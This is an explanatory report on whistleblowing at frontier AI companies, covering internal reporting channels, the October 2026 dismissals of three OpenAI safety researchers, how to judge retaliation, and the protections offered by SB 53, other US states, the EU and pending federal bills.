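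The channel is for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That description could cover a large share of the workforce or only the safety team, and it excludes contractors. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, so someone could report an honest but weakly supported suspicion and have no legal protection.

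OpenAI's policy is broader than the law in that it does not limit the anonymous channel to particular employees. But AIWI found no mention in it of the monthly updates, quarterly board reports or annual notices. OpenAI may provide them anyway, but staff who read the policy would not know to expect them.

### How the companies compare

The table combines the four companies' survey answers from November 2025 with OpenAI's policy of January 2026 and Anthropic's framework of July 2026.

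| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework only | Code of conduct; other policies are internal | None |
| Concerns accepted | Lawbreaking, framework breaches, other safety risks, pressure to stay silent | The same, plus misleading outsiders | The same as Anthropic | Lawbreaking |
| Anonymous reports | Technical safeguards, plus confidentiality for named reporters | The same as OpenAI | Technical safeguards | Allowed, with no technical safeguards specified |
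| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | "Promptly" for framework breaches | 7, 30 and 90 days | None |
| Complaints about senior people | Conflict check; no separate procedure | Board member receives complaints about the safety officer | Investigators may act without management's approval | Investigators may act without management's approval |

Google DeepMind looks strong here, but outsiders cannot check most of its answers against a published policy. The companies may also have rated themselves generously. OpenAI, for example, chose the option that it fully protects disclosures to outsiders, which included journalists and civil-society groups, but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. It also answered that staff could report to a board member, but its 2026 policy does not include board members in its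 examples of recipients.

### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 AIWI began the Publish Your Policies campaign, which more than 35 former AI company employees, lawyers, academics and others signed. It asked companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then figures on how people used the channels and what happened to their reports. *Call on AI Companies*, a post announcing the campaign, argues that these policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. AIWI adds that companies in other industries already publish theirs, as does the chipmaking-equipment manufacturer ASML.

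OpenAI had already published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit papers. AIWI reviewed it and sent the company 13 recommendations. The 13-page replacement at least partly met eight of them, although OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. AIWI credited Anthropic with acting without pressure from a scandal or regulator, and with being the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its own channel.

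As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI explained that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". This does not explain why people considering a job there shouldn't see it. Meta and Alphabet did not respond when the news site Transformer asked about publishing theirs. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

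The Information suggested that OpenAI's new policy could put pressure on its rivals. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and AIWI warns that such policies generally give employees no rights they can enforce in court.

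### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Evidence from staff is limited. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and other companies worried about their employers' approach to AI, but gives neither the number of respondents nor the questions. Employees can also worry about a company's strategy while trusting its compliance team.

Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey by OAISIS, the group now called AIWI, in which staff either did not know of any channel or feared retaliation if they used one. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought that telling a journalist anonymously might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a structured channel. Wilson and colleagues published these comments before the full results and did not give a sample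 size, so the comments do not show how common these fears are.

Some AI researchers were already taking their concerns outside their companies. In 2024 Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone had written a report on AI risks, told TIME that the firm had become a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers at leading AI companies.

In a newer survey, AIWI and Coventry University ask staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI which reporting channels they know, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. This may encourage honest answers, but it also means that AIWI's promised report will not show which company's channel works best. AIWI tries to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer, but people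 with a grievance may still be more likely to take part.

### One concern, day by day

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company finds that her team has marked a safety test as passed after completing only 40 of its 200 planned runs. The company plans to release the model in three weeks. She raises the incomplete test with the head of her five-person team, who replies that the other runs would change nothing.

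On day 1, she reports it anonymously from her own phone, giving the number of runs, the location of the log and the release date. If the company accepted only reports of lawbreaking, it might reject hers at once.

On day 2, a compliance officer acknowledges the report and asks which details could identify her. The team head works under the company's safety officer, so the case goes to an executive outside that chain of command. Under a weaker policy, the safety officer might forward the complaint to the team head, who could identify her from their conversation.

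**On day 4**, a technical reviewer from another department requests the logs of six recent tests, including hers, and confirms that the team skipped 160 runs. An investigator without technical help might have accepted the team's summary, which was marked "passed".

**Day 6.** The team head produces a written approval for a shorter test. The reviewer discovers that it was for an earlier, less capable model. The team head had misapplied a real approval, and the company might have accused him of falsifying the result if it had not heard from him.

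**On day 8**, the executive tells the people responsible for the release, who order the missing runs. Without a deadline in the policy, the review might still have been unfinished on release day. Reviewers might also have closed the case on the basis of the old approval if the policy had only required them to check that the right people had approved the test.

On day 14, the runs show nothing alarming and the release stays on schedule. The engineer receives an explanation and a way to appeal. Her report was justified even though the model passed, because nobody knew beforehand that it would pass.

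On **day 50**, Compliance asks her whether anyone has treated her differently since the report. OpenAI says it may make a similar check 30 to 45 days after closing certain misconduct cases, such as harassment or retaliation, but doesn't promise one for safety concerns.

At the end of the quarter, the board learns that this was the second shortened test that year and orders an audit. Without a record of the first, the directors would probably have treated the second as an isolated mistake.

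### Dissent outside the formal channel

Most disagreements don't need a formal case. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions first, because judging them often takes a lot of context. On an internal message board or in an open memo, colleagues can add evidence, correct mistakes and discover that others share their doubts. However, the author has to be willing to be named, and management can ignore even a popular memo unless someone is required to answer it.

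Staff also need enough information to make informed objections. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since July 2026 it has guaranteed the unredacted version to only some of them, at least 200 people, and given the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth, but it means fewer people can spot a mistake that depends on a redacted passage.

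Some organisations might prefer to appoint a critic to argue against each major release. This spares junior staff from volunteering, but colleagues may dismiss the objections as part of the job. The critic would be harder to dismiss if they really doubted the plan and decision-makers had to reply to them in writing.

Formal channels can also bury a concern. A manager who doesn't want to answer an open memo can tell its author to take it to Compliance, where it becomes a confidential case that colleagues can no longer discuss. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers wrote in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before approaching the media. This doesn't show how often the channels fail, because journalists rarely hear from people whose concerns a company resolved.

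To prevent this, a company can let people keep arguing openly at work after they file a report, and let them take their concerns outside the company without asking permission. OpenAI allows staff to contact government authorities at any time without telling the company. Its policy gives no similar permission to approach an independent evaluator such as METR, and this gap is relevant to the dismissals of October 2026.

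## Judging whether a dismissal was retaliation

An employer that dismisses a critic nearly always gives a reason unrelated to the criticism, and sometimes the reason is true. Even when the critic did break a rule, a manager who resents the criticism may dismiss them for a breach that would have earned someone else a warning. An outsider, a board or a court therefore has to ask whether the company would have dismissed the same person for the same act if they had never criticised it.

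### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face incident, he was the technical contact for METR. Balesni took part in the same investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

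The dismissals followed a search for a leak. In early September The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Within days Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to ask why OpenAI had released a model that it admitted would be harder to monitor. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, retold in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team then called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of describing its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the team found that the chats with Greenblatt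 used disappearing messages, which are deleted after a fixed time.

The three dismissed employees each report a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his account of a security guard taking his badge and walking him out. In posts quoted by NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

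Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking the Astra story, which they say undermined their own work on limiting such designs. They write that Korbak tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still developing "in real time" during the investigation. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers and coordinated with board members and senior executives. Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

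The three end the letter by asking OpenAI to keep its promise of ongoing access for outside evaluators, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for a review of their dismissals or for their jobs back.

OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. In the statement Chan quotes, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company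 does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin adds that the lawmakers cited a New York Times report about two other warnings. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast. Public accounts do not identify those employees. Representative Casar's office (2026) had called an earlier OpenAI response about its security incidents "insufficient". The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but none appears to be public as of early December.

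### Applying five tests

None of the usual signs of retaliation is conclusive, because each has an innocent explanation.

| Test | Suggests retaliation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The dismissal came soon after the employee objected | The employee objects often, or the breach was also recent |
| Stated reason | It changed or grew when someone challenged it | Investigators found more, or the first statement was deliberately brief |
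| Treatment of others | Colleagues did the same and kept their jobs | Their breaches were less serious, or nobody knew of them |
| Clarity of the rule | The employer wrote or reinterpreted it afterwards | Anyone in the job would have known the act was forbidden |
| Independence of the investigator | The investigator answers to the person criticised | Someone independent checked the findings |

The timing of the October dismissals is consistent with both sides' accounts. METR published its report in late August and the Astra article appeared days later, so a company angry about either might have acted when OpenAI did. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, emphasise a different sequence of events. On 12 September Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed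 a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals followed two days later. Koch, who founded AIWI, campaigns for whistleblowers. The sequence makes OpenAI look inconsistent, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to punish contact with evaluators would have been better off acting in a quieter week.

OpenAI's public reason has stayed fairly consistent. Its first statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), already accused the three of breaking rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The word "accessing" fits the charge about the executive's email, so OpenAI probably did not invent that charge after Wang went public. But the wording could also cover almost any dispute over sharing information, and OpenAI spoke of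 repeated violations only after the open letter appeared. If Korbak is right that he heard a single reason, the company either withheld the others from him or added them later. Adding them later would suggest a pretext, whereas withholding them would be unfair to him but would not suggest one.

Little is public about how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. According to the open letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and the company evidently did not dismiss them all. This counts against the idea that it punishes anyone who shares Wang's opinions. It is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats contact with evaluators, which few employees had. A reviewer would need to know whether others used disappearing messages with METR or Redwood, or still had access to an inbox they no longer needed, and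 what happened to them.

OpenAI says its policies are clear, but it has made that claim harder to defend by saying it agrees with the researchers' recommendations. One of these is to set out how staff may work with outside groups "so that no one has to guess". Both statements can be true only if the breach concerned something other than the rules on such work, such as use of the inbox. OpenAI has not said whether that was the case.

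OpenAI's own security staff seem to have run the investigation, and no outside investigator has come forward. A security team knows how to trace a document, but under pressure to find a leaker it may mistake ordinary contact with outsiders for evidence of guilt. OpenAI did have a reason to be strict. Free Press Journal notes that weeks earlier, authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

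The evidence of unfair procedure is stronger than the evidence of a retaliatory motive. If the three are describing their exits accurately, OpenAI gave Korbak no chance to answer a specific charge and never asked any of them about a board-level memo that colleagues now accuse them of sharing. That would be unfair even if all three had broken a rule. To judge the motive, someone would have to read the surviving messages and the policies as they stood in September, compare other cases, and find out when the company decided to dismiss them, but none of that information is public.

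### How far timing should move a judgement

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 100 safety researchers lose their jobs and that 20 of the dismissals are retaliation. Angry managers tend to act quickly, so 16 of those 20 come within two months of the researcher raising a concern. The other 80 dismissals have nothing to do with any concern, but safety researchers often raise concerns as part of their work, so 32 of the 80 also come within two months of one.

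If an outsider knows only that a dismissal came soon after the employee raised a concern, the case is therefore one of 48, of which 16 are retaliation. The timing raises the probability of retaliation from 20% to 33%, which is enough to justify an inquiry but not nearly enough to conclude that the dismissal was retaliation.

The proportion would be much higher among people who rarely complain. If only 4 of the 80 unrelated dismissals followed a concern so closely, 16 of the 20 suspicious cases, or 80%, would be retaliation. Timing is therefore weakest as evidence about people whose job is to object. Korbak dealt with METR throughout its investigation, so a dismissal at almost any point that summer would have looked suspicious.

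When the employer began considering dismissal also matters. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that an employer may go ahead with a step it was considering before it learned of a complaint. An investigator should look for the first message that mentions dismissal and check whether it was sent before or after the employee raised the concern.

### Who has to prove what

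Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for a poor reason or none unless a law forbids the reason. An employee who sues for retaliation usually must show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew or suspected it, and that the dismissal was connected to it. In many ordinary cases the employer then only has to state a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext.

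Many whistleblower laws are more favourable to employees. Under California's general whistleblower law and SB 53, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees suing under the general law need not prove that the employer's stated reason was false. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower under a similar federal law need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

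An employee who did break the rules can still win a case under these laws. The company has to show that it would have dismissed a colleague who committed the same breach but had reported nothing, so records of how it handled earlier breaches may matter more than its evidence about this one.

The October researchers would face a problem before that stage, because SB 53 protects reports to certain authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, and an outside evaluator is neither. A court might therefore reject a claim even if OpenAI had dismissed Korbak for being too candid with METR. A board can ask more broadly whether the company punished someone for useful honesty, and it can correct an unfair decision without proving that anyone broke the law.

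### When an evaluator needs to know a secret

The conflict behind the October dispute will recur wherever companies invite outsiders in. An evaluator is useful only if it learns things the company would not publish, and the employee who deals with it has to decide repeatedly how much to explain. If an evaluator asks why a log has a gap, an honest answer might reveal an unreleased monitoring tool, while a refusal might leave the evaluator with a false picture of the incident. If the employee asks the lawyers and they take a week to reply, a short investigation may already be over.

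Balesni's task was even harder, because companies can hardly agree to avoid designs that make models impossible to monitor without discussing those designs, which are among their most valuable secrets.

The company has a serious argument for controlling what employees tell outsiders, because a design mentioned in a private chat may reach a competitor. Disappearing messages increase the risk by destroying the evidence of what the employee disclosed, and they also leave an honest employee unable to show that a conversation was harmless. But many people leave the setting on in all their chats. Evaluators also often learn which records to request through informal conversation, so a company that approves every message decides what its own auditor finds out.

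The company could fix some of this with a page of rules written before the evaluator arrives. The rules can list what the company's contact may share freely, what needs approval and who must answer approval requests within a day. The company can also provide a channel that keeps records and forbid disappearing messages for this work. If a manager blocks an answer, the contact should be free to tell the evaluator that the company has withheld something, without revealing what it is, so that the evaluator can mention the gap in its report. The evaluator's contract could also let it interview any contact the company removes. METR's silence about the dismissals is hard to interpret, because METR depends on OpenAI for access and may also owe it confidentiality.

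### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superintelligent AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. The company accused them of leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what they had allegedly leaked. According to Free Press Journal, Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

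*OpenAI #8*, a 2024 post by Mowshowitz, summarises Aschenbrenner's fuller account. Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and he shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He says the company told him that he would not have lost his job without the memo. If this is true, he was dismissed rather than warned because of the memo, which makes it a contributing factor in the legal sense. Mowshowitz cautions that this is only one side of the story. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

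Two facts make his account less certain. OpenAI fired Izmailov over the same alleged leak, though he is not known to have written such a memo. Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* places the dismissals after an internal power struggle. Managers might have wanted Aschenbrenner gone because of his loyalties, whatever they thought of his views on security.

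The 2024 case counts both against and for the researchers dismissed in 2026. After it, OpenAI's staff had reason to know that they could be dismissed for sharing documents with outside researchers, but the company also had more than two years to write down what staff may share.

The dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 raises different questions, because OpenAI's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not anything to do with information. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a campaign group's press release that cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users. She had also argued that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to the radio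 station KFGO.

Outsiders cannot judge from her record of dissent whether the dismissal was retaliation, since someone can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague. As in October, the timing adds little, because objecting to risky products was part of her job. An investigator would want to know when the colleague complained, whether he had a stake in the product she opposed, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who supported that product. The colleague's privacy is a good reason to keep most of those facts from the press, but not from an independent reviewer.

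### Why colleagues fall silent

A dismissal can have a chilling effect even when it was justified. OpenAI's staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that the company blames mishandled information. Unless someone has told them more, they don't know which message, document or click broke the rules, so the safest course is to avoid anything that resembles what the three were doing. An engineer who would once have answered an evaluator's question promptly may now send it to the legal department. The company gets fewer leaks but also fewer warnings, and it has no way to tell how many warnings it has lost.

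OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. Details could reveal the secrets it is trying to protect, invade somebody's privacy or invite a lawsuit. It could still give the dismissed employees the details in private, as Balesni invited it to do, and explain the rule to everyone else without describing the breach. A memo promising that nobody loses their job for raising concerns does little to clarify whether employees may raise them with METR.

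The dismissed employees can also add to the fear. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The warning may be justified, but if she has misread OpenAI's motives, it will frighten colleagues away from work that never put their jobs at risk.

### What an independent review could repair

A reviewer can examine confidential evidence that outsiders cannot see and report conclusions without publishing that evidence. The board's independent members should choose someone who has not worked for the company's management or the evaluators involved. Because the field is so small, the reviewer would probably be an employment lawyer or a retired judge with a technical adviser.

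Much of the October dispute looks checkable. Wang's account is the easiest to test, because her request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both have left dated records. Any written exchange between Korbak and METR can be checked against METR's records, if METR agrees to share them. Balesni's managers and the board members he dealt with can say what they approved. The deleted Signal messages may be unrecoverable. If so, the reviewer should say that the question is open and not treat the deletion as proof of a leak.

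The published findings could be short, but staff need to learn whether a written rule existed at the time, whether each person broke it, how the company had treated earlier breaches and who made the decision. If a dismissal was wrong, the company can offer the person their job back or compensate them, including for lost equity. It can also give them a statement to show future employers, which matters in a field where rumours spread quickly. If a dismissal was right, the review clears the company more convincingly than its own press statements can, and shows everyone else what conduct can lead to dismissal. A reviewer might also find a real breach that deserved only a warning.

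By the time even a good review is finished, the employee has usually found other work, and managers have publicly committed themselves to their version of events. A company can avoid much of the damage by adding a step before it dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator. It would put the charge in writing, give the employee a few days to answer, and leave the decision to someone the employee has not criticised. If the company fears a leak in the meantime, it can suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems while continuing to pay them.

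## Taking a concern to regulators, legislators or the public

An employee can take a concern outside the company if the company has ignored it or if the employee has good reason not to trust the internal channel. The order of steps matters more than it does when reporting internally, because the law protects disclosures to some recipients and not others, and nobody can take a disclosure back.

### Five steps, in order

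An employee should get legal advice before copying a file or calling an official. The lawyer should work for the employee alone and know the whistleblower law where the employee works, since protection varies greatly between US states. The Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or a government official. But the immunity applies only when the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone worried about a danger that breaks no law should therefore ask the lawyer how much to reveal before sharing the details.

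The second step is to preserve evidence. The safest evidence is usually dated notes of who said what and where the company keeps the relevant records, provided the notes leave out technical secrets. Employees can normally also keep their own contract, appraisals and any policy the company gave them. Copying test logs or code to a personal device is much riskier, because it gives the company a separate reason to dismiss them and perhaps to sue. A regulator that knows a log exists can demand the original. Courts sometimes excuse employees who copied documents to prove wrongdoing, but this depends on the jurisdiction and how much they took, so employees should ask the lawyer before copying anything. They should use a personal device to keep notes and call the lawyer, and turn off disappearing messages, which can look like concealment.

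Next, the employee can check their judgement with an independent expert. This rarely requires revealing secrets. For example, an outside researcher can assess whether a model that passes a particular published test could still help someone attack a water plant, without learning which company or model prompted the question. The answer may show that the worry is unfounded. If it doesn't, the employee will be better able to explain the danger to an official who has never trained a model.

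An employee who decides to report a concern outside the company can go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. A regulator can demand documents and keep the employee's name confidential, but may lack technical staff or any power over the danger. Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, though they can seldom order a company to take immediate action. Journalists can act fastest and reach the most people, but US law gives employees the least protection for talking to them.

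The last decision is whether to report before or after resigning. An employee who stays can see whether the company fixes the problem and can answer a regulator's follow-up questions from current knowledge, but they can also lose their job. Someone who has left risks less but may no longer have legal protection. California's AI safety law covers employees with certain responsibilities and does not mention former employees, so a person who wants its protection would do better to report before handing in their notice.

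### Who can help

AIWI runs a free service called Third Opinion that lets insiders check a concern with independent experts. An insider sends a question through an anonymous tool, AIWI helps remove confidential details, and the experts answer it. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm that represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, gives legal advice and represents clients. The Signals Network helps whistleblowers find lawyers, psychological support and, if necessary, somewhere safe to stay.

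Psst.org is designed for insiders who each know only part of a story. They deposit what they know in an encrypted digital safe, and if several deposits concern the same matter, the organisation can help the depositors come forward together. This suits someone who has seen one ambiguous incident and does not want to be the only witness.

Insiders should ask any such group at the start whether it is acting as their lawyer. If it isn't, a court could make its staff reveal what the insider told them. Some of these groups also campaign for stronger whistleblower laws and benefit when a case becomes famous, which is a reason to get advice about going public from someone who wouldn't benefit from the publicity.

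### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 is the first US state law with whistleblower protections specifically for employees of companies developing the most advanced AI. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, bars a "frontier developer" from retaliating against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or from using a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure. This ban applies to every company above the law's computing threshold, whatever its revenue, unlike the duty to run an internal reporting channel.

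The ban covers the same safety staff as the internal channel and the same two kinds of disclosure: dangers from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of the law's transparency rules. The law protects an employee who has reasonable cause for the belief and tells:

- the state Attorney General, who also runs a whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over them at work
- another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

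Journalists, outside evaluators and city councils are not on this list, and neither are state legislators.

The second kind of disclosure is useful because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. An employee can therefore report a breach of the framework without having to show that anyone might die. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Employees outside safety roles can report such breaches too, because SB 53 leaves intact California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, which covers violations of any law.

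An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. The employee can also ask for a temporary order against retaliation while the case continues. The court must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to grant the order, and the company cannot suspend it by appealing. This may be the most valuable remedy for someone in a fast-moving field, where a victory three years later would come after several generations of models. The order cannot stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated, so the two sides may argue from the start over the real reason for a punishment.

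SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, but it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymised annual summary of them. The summaries are due from January 2027, so there is no official count yet of how many people have used the law.

### Other American states

In states without a law like SB 53, a whistleblower in a private company usually has to point to a broken law to be protected. Tech Policy Press names New York as the exception, but Illinois is another. According to LawAI, the Illinois statute protects any employee who discloses information in the good-faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

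Section 740 of New York's Labor Law uses a similar standard but requires the belief to be reasonable. It covers former employees and people working as independent contractors. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem, before going to a "public body", which includes regulators, Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies. They can skip this step in several situations, such as an imminent and serious danger to the public. Remedies include reinstatement and lost pay, and a court can add punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously or wilfully.

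Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so New York's broader law covers only part of their workforce. Two engineers who hear the same warning in the same video meeting may have different rights if one works in Manhattan and the other in San Francisco.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 rather than a whistleblower code of its own. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of the act. Each member state implements the directive through national law, so procedures and remedies differ between countries.

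The directive covers many more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it protects the self-employed, contractors' and suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former workers, as long as they learned of the breach through work. When they report, they must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If they then suffer harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for reasons other than the report. They are also not liable for disclosing a trade secret if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach.

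Whistleblowers can start inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can go public if the authority fails to take appropriate action within three months, or six in complex cases. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. No US law discussed here protects disclosure to the press in this way.

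In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for reports about the models' providers. Insiders can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer in California can use the tool, but anonymity may be the only real protection it offers them, because national employment laws in Europe may not protect them from dismissal by an American employer.

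### The federal bills

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with three Republican and three Democratic senators. It would protect disclosures about "substantial and specific" dangers that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not a company has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold say it would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or criminal steal a model. The bill would protect employees who report to appropriate government officials or inside the company, but not those who go to the media or watchdog groups.

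In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Tech Policy Press considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment extends protection to contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. All three proposals were still pending in late August 2026, and there has been no sign since then that any has become law. Someone deciding whether to speak cannot safely rely on them without first checking the final text of the defence bill.

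For decades, the law has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. But those cases concerned dangers that judges could picture, and it is uncertain how a court would treat a warning based on a test score and an argument about what a future model might do.

### One lawful danger under each law

Suppose a tester discovers that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through taking over the controls of a small water plant. Her team estimates that an attack could seriously injure 30 people. The company's safety framework covers only biological weapons and loss of control. The company has said nothing false about the model and plans to release it next month with safeguards that she can bypass in an afternoon. She wants to tell a government official.

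| Law | Would it protect her report? | An independent contractor who found the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No, since the release breaks no law | No |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| New York | Yes, if her belief is reasonable and she has told her supervisor | Yes |
| Illinois | Yes, if she acts in good faith | Only if the law treats them as an employee |
| EU directive and AI Act | Possibly | Yes, on the same terms |
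| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Yes | Only in the defence-bill version |

SB 53 does not protect her, for two reasons. Her team's estimate does not exceed 50 casualties, and a person directs each step of the attack, whereas the law covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Because of the second reason, she would still have no protection if her team revised its estimate to 300 injuries.

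The result could be different if the company had promised in its framework not to release models that help amateurs attack infrastructure. Releasing such a model could then violate the framework and so break the law, and she could report that. The company therefore partly decides which warnings the law protects when it writes its framework, and a vague one leaves its staff with fewer rights.

In the EU, the result depends on how large the danger is. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks that can spread at scale. One attack on one plant may not qualify, but a method that thousands of users could repeat probably would. Releasing the model anyway might then be a breach, and the directive also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking it.

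Even in New York, the tester would lack federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, because she isn't reporting a suspected violation of the law. She should describe the danger, say which records prove it and let the agency demand them.

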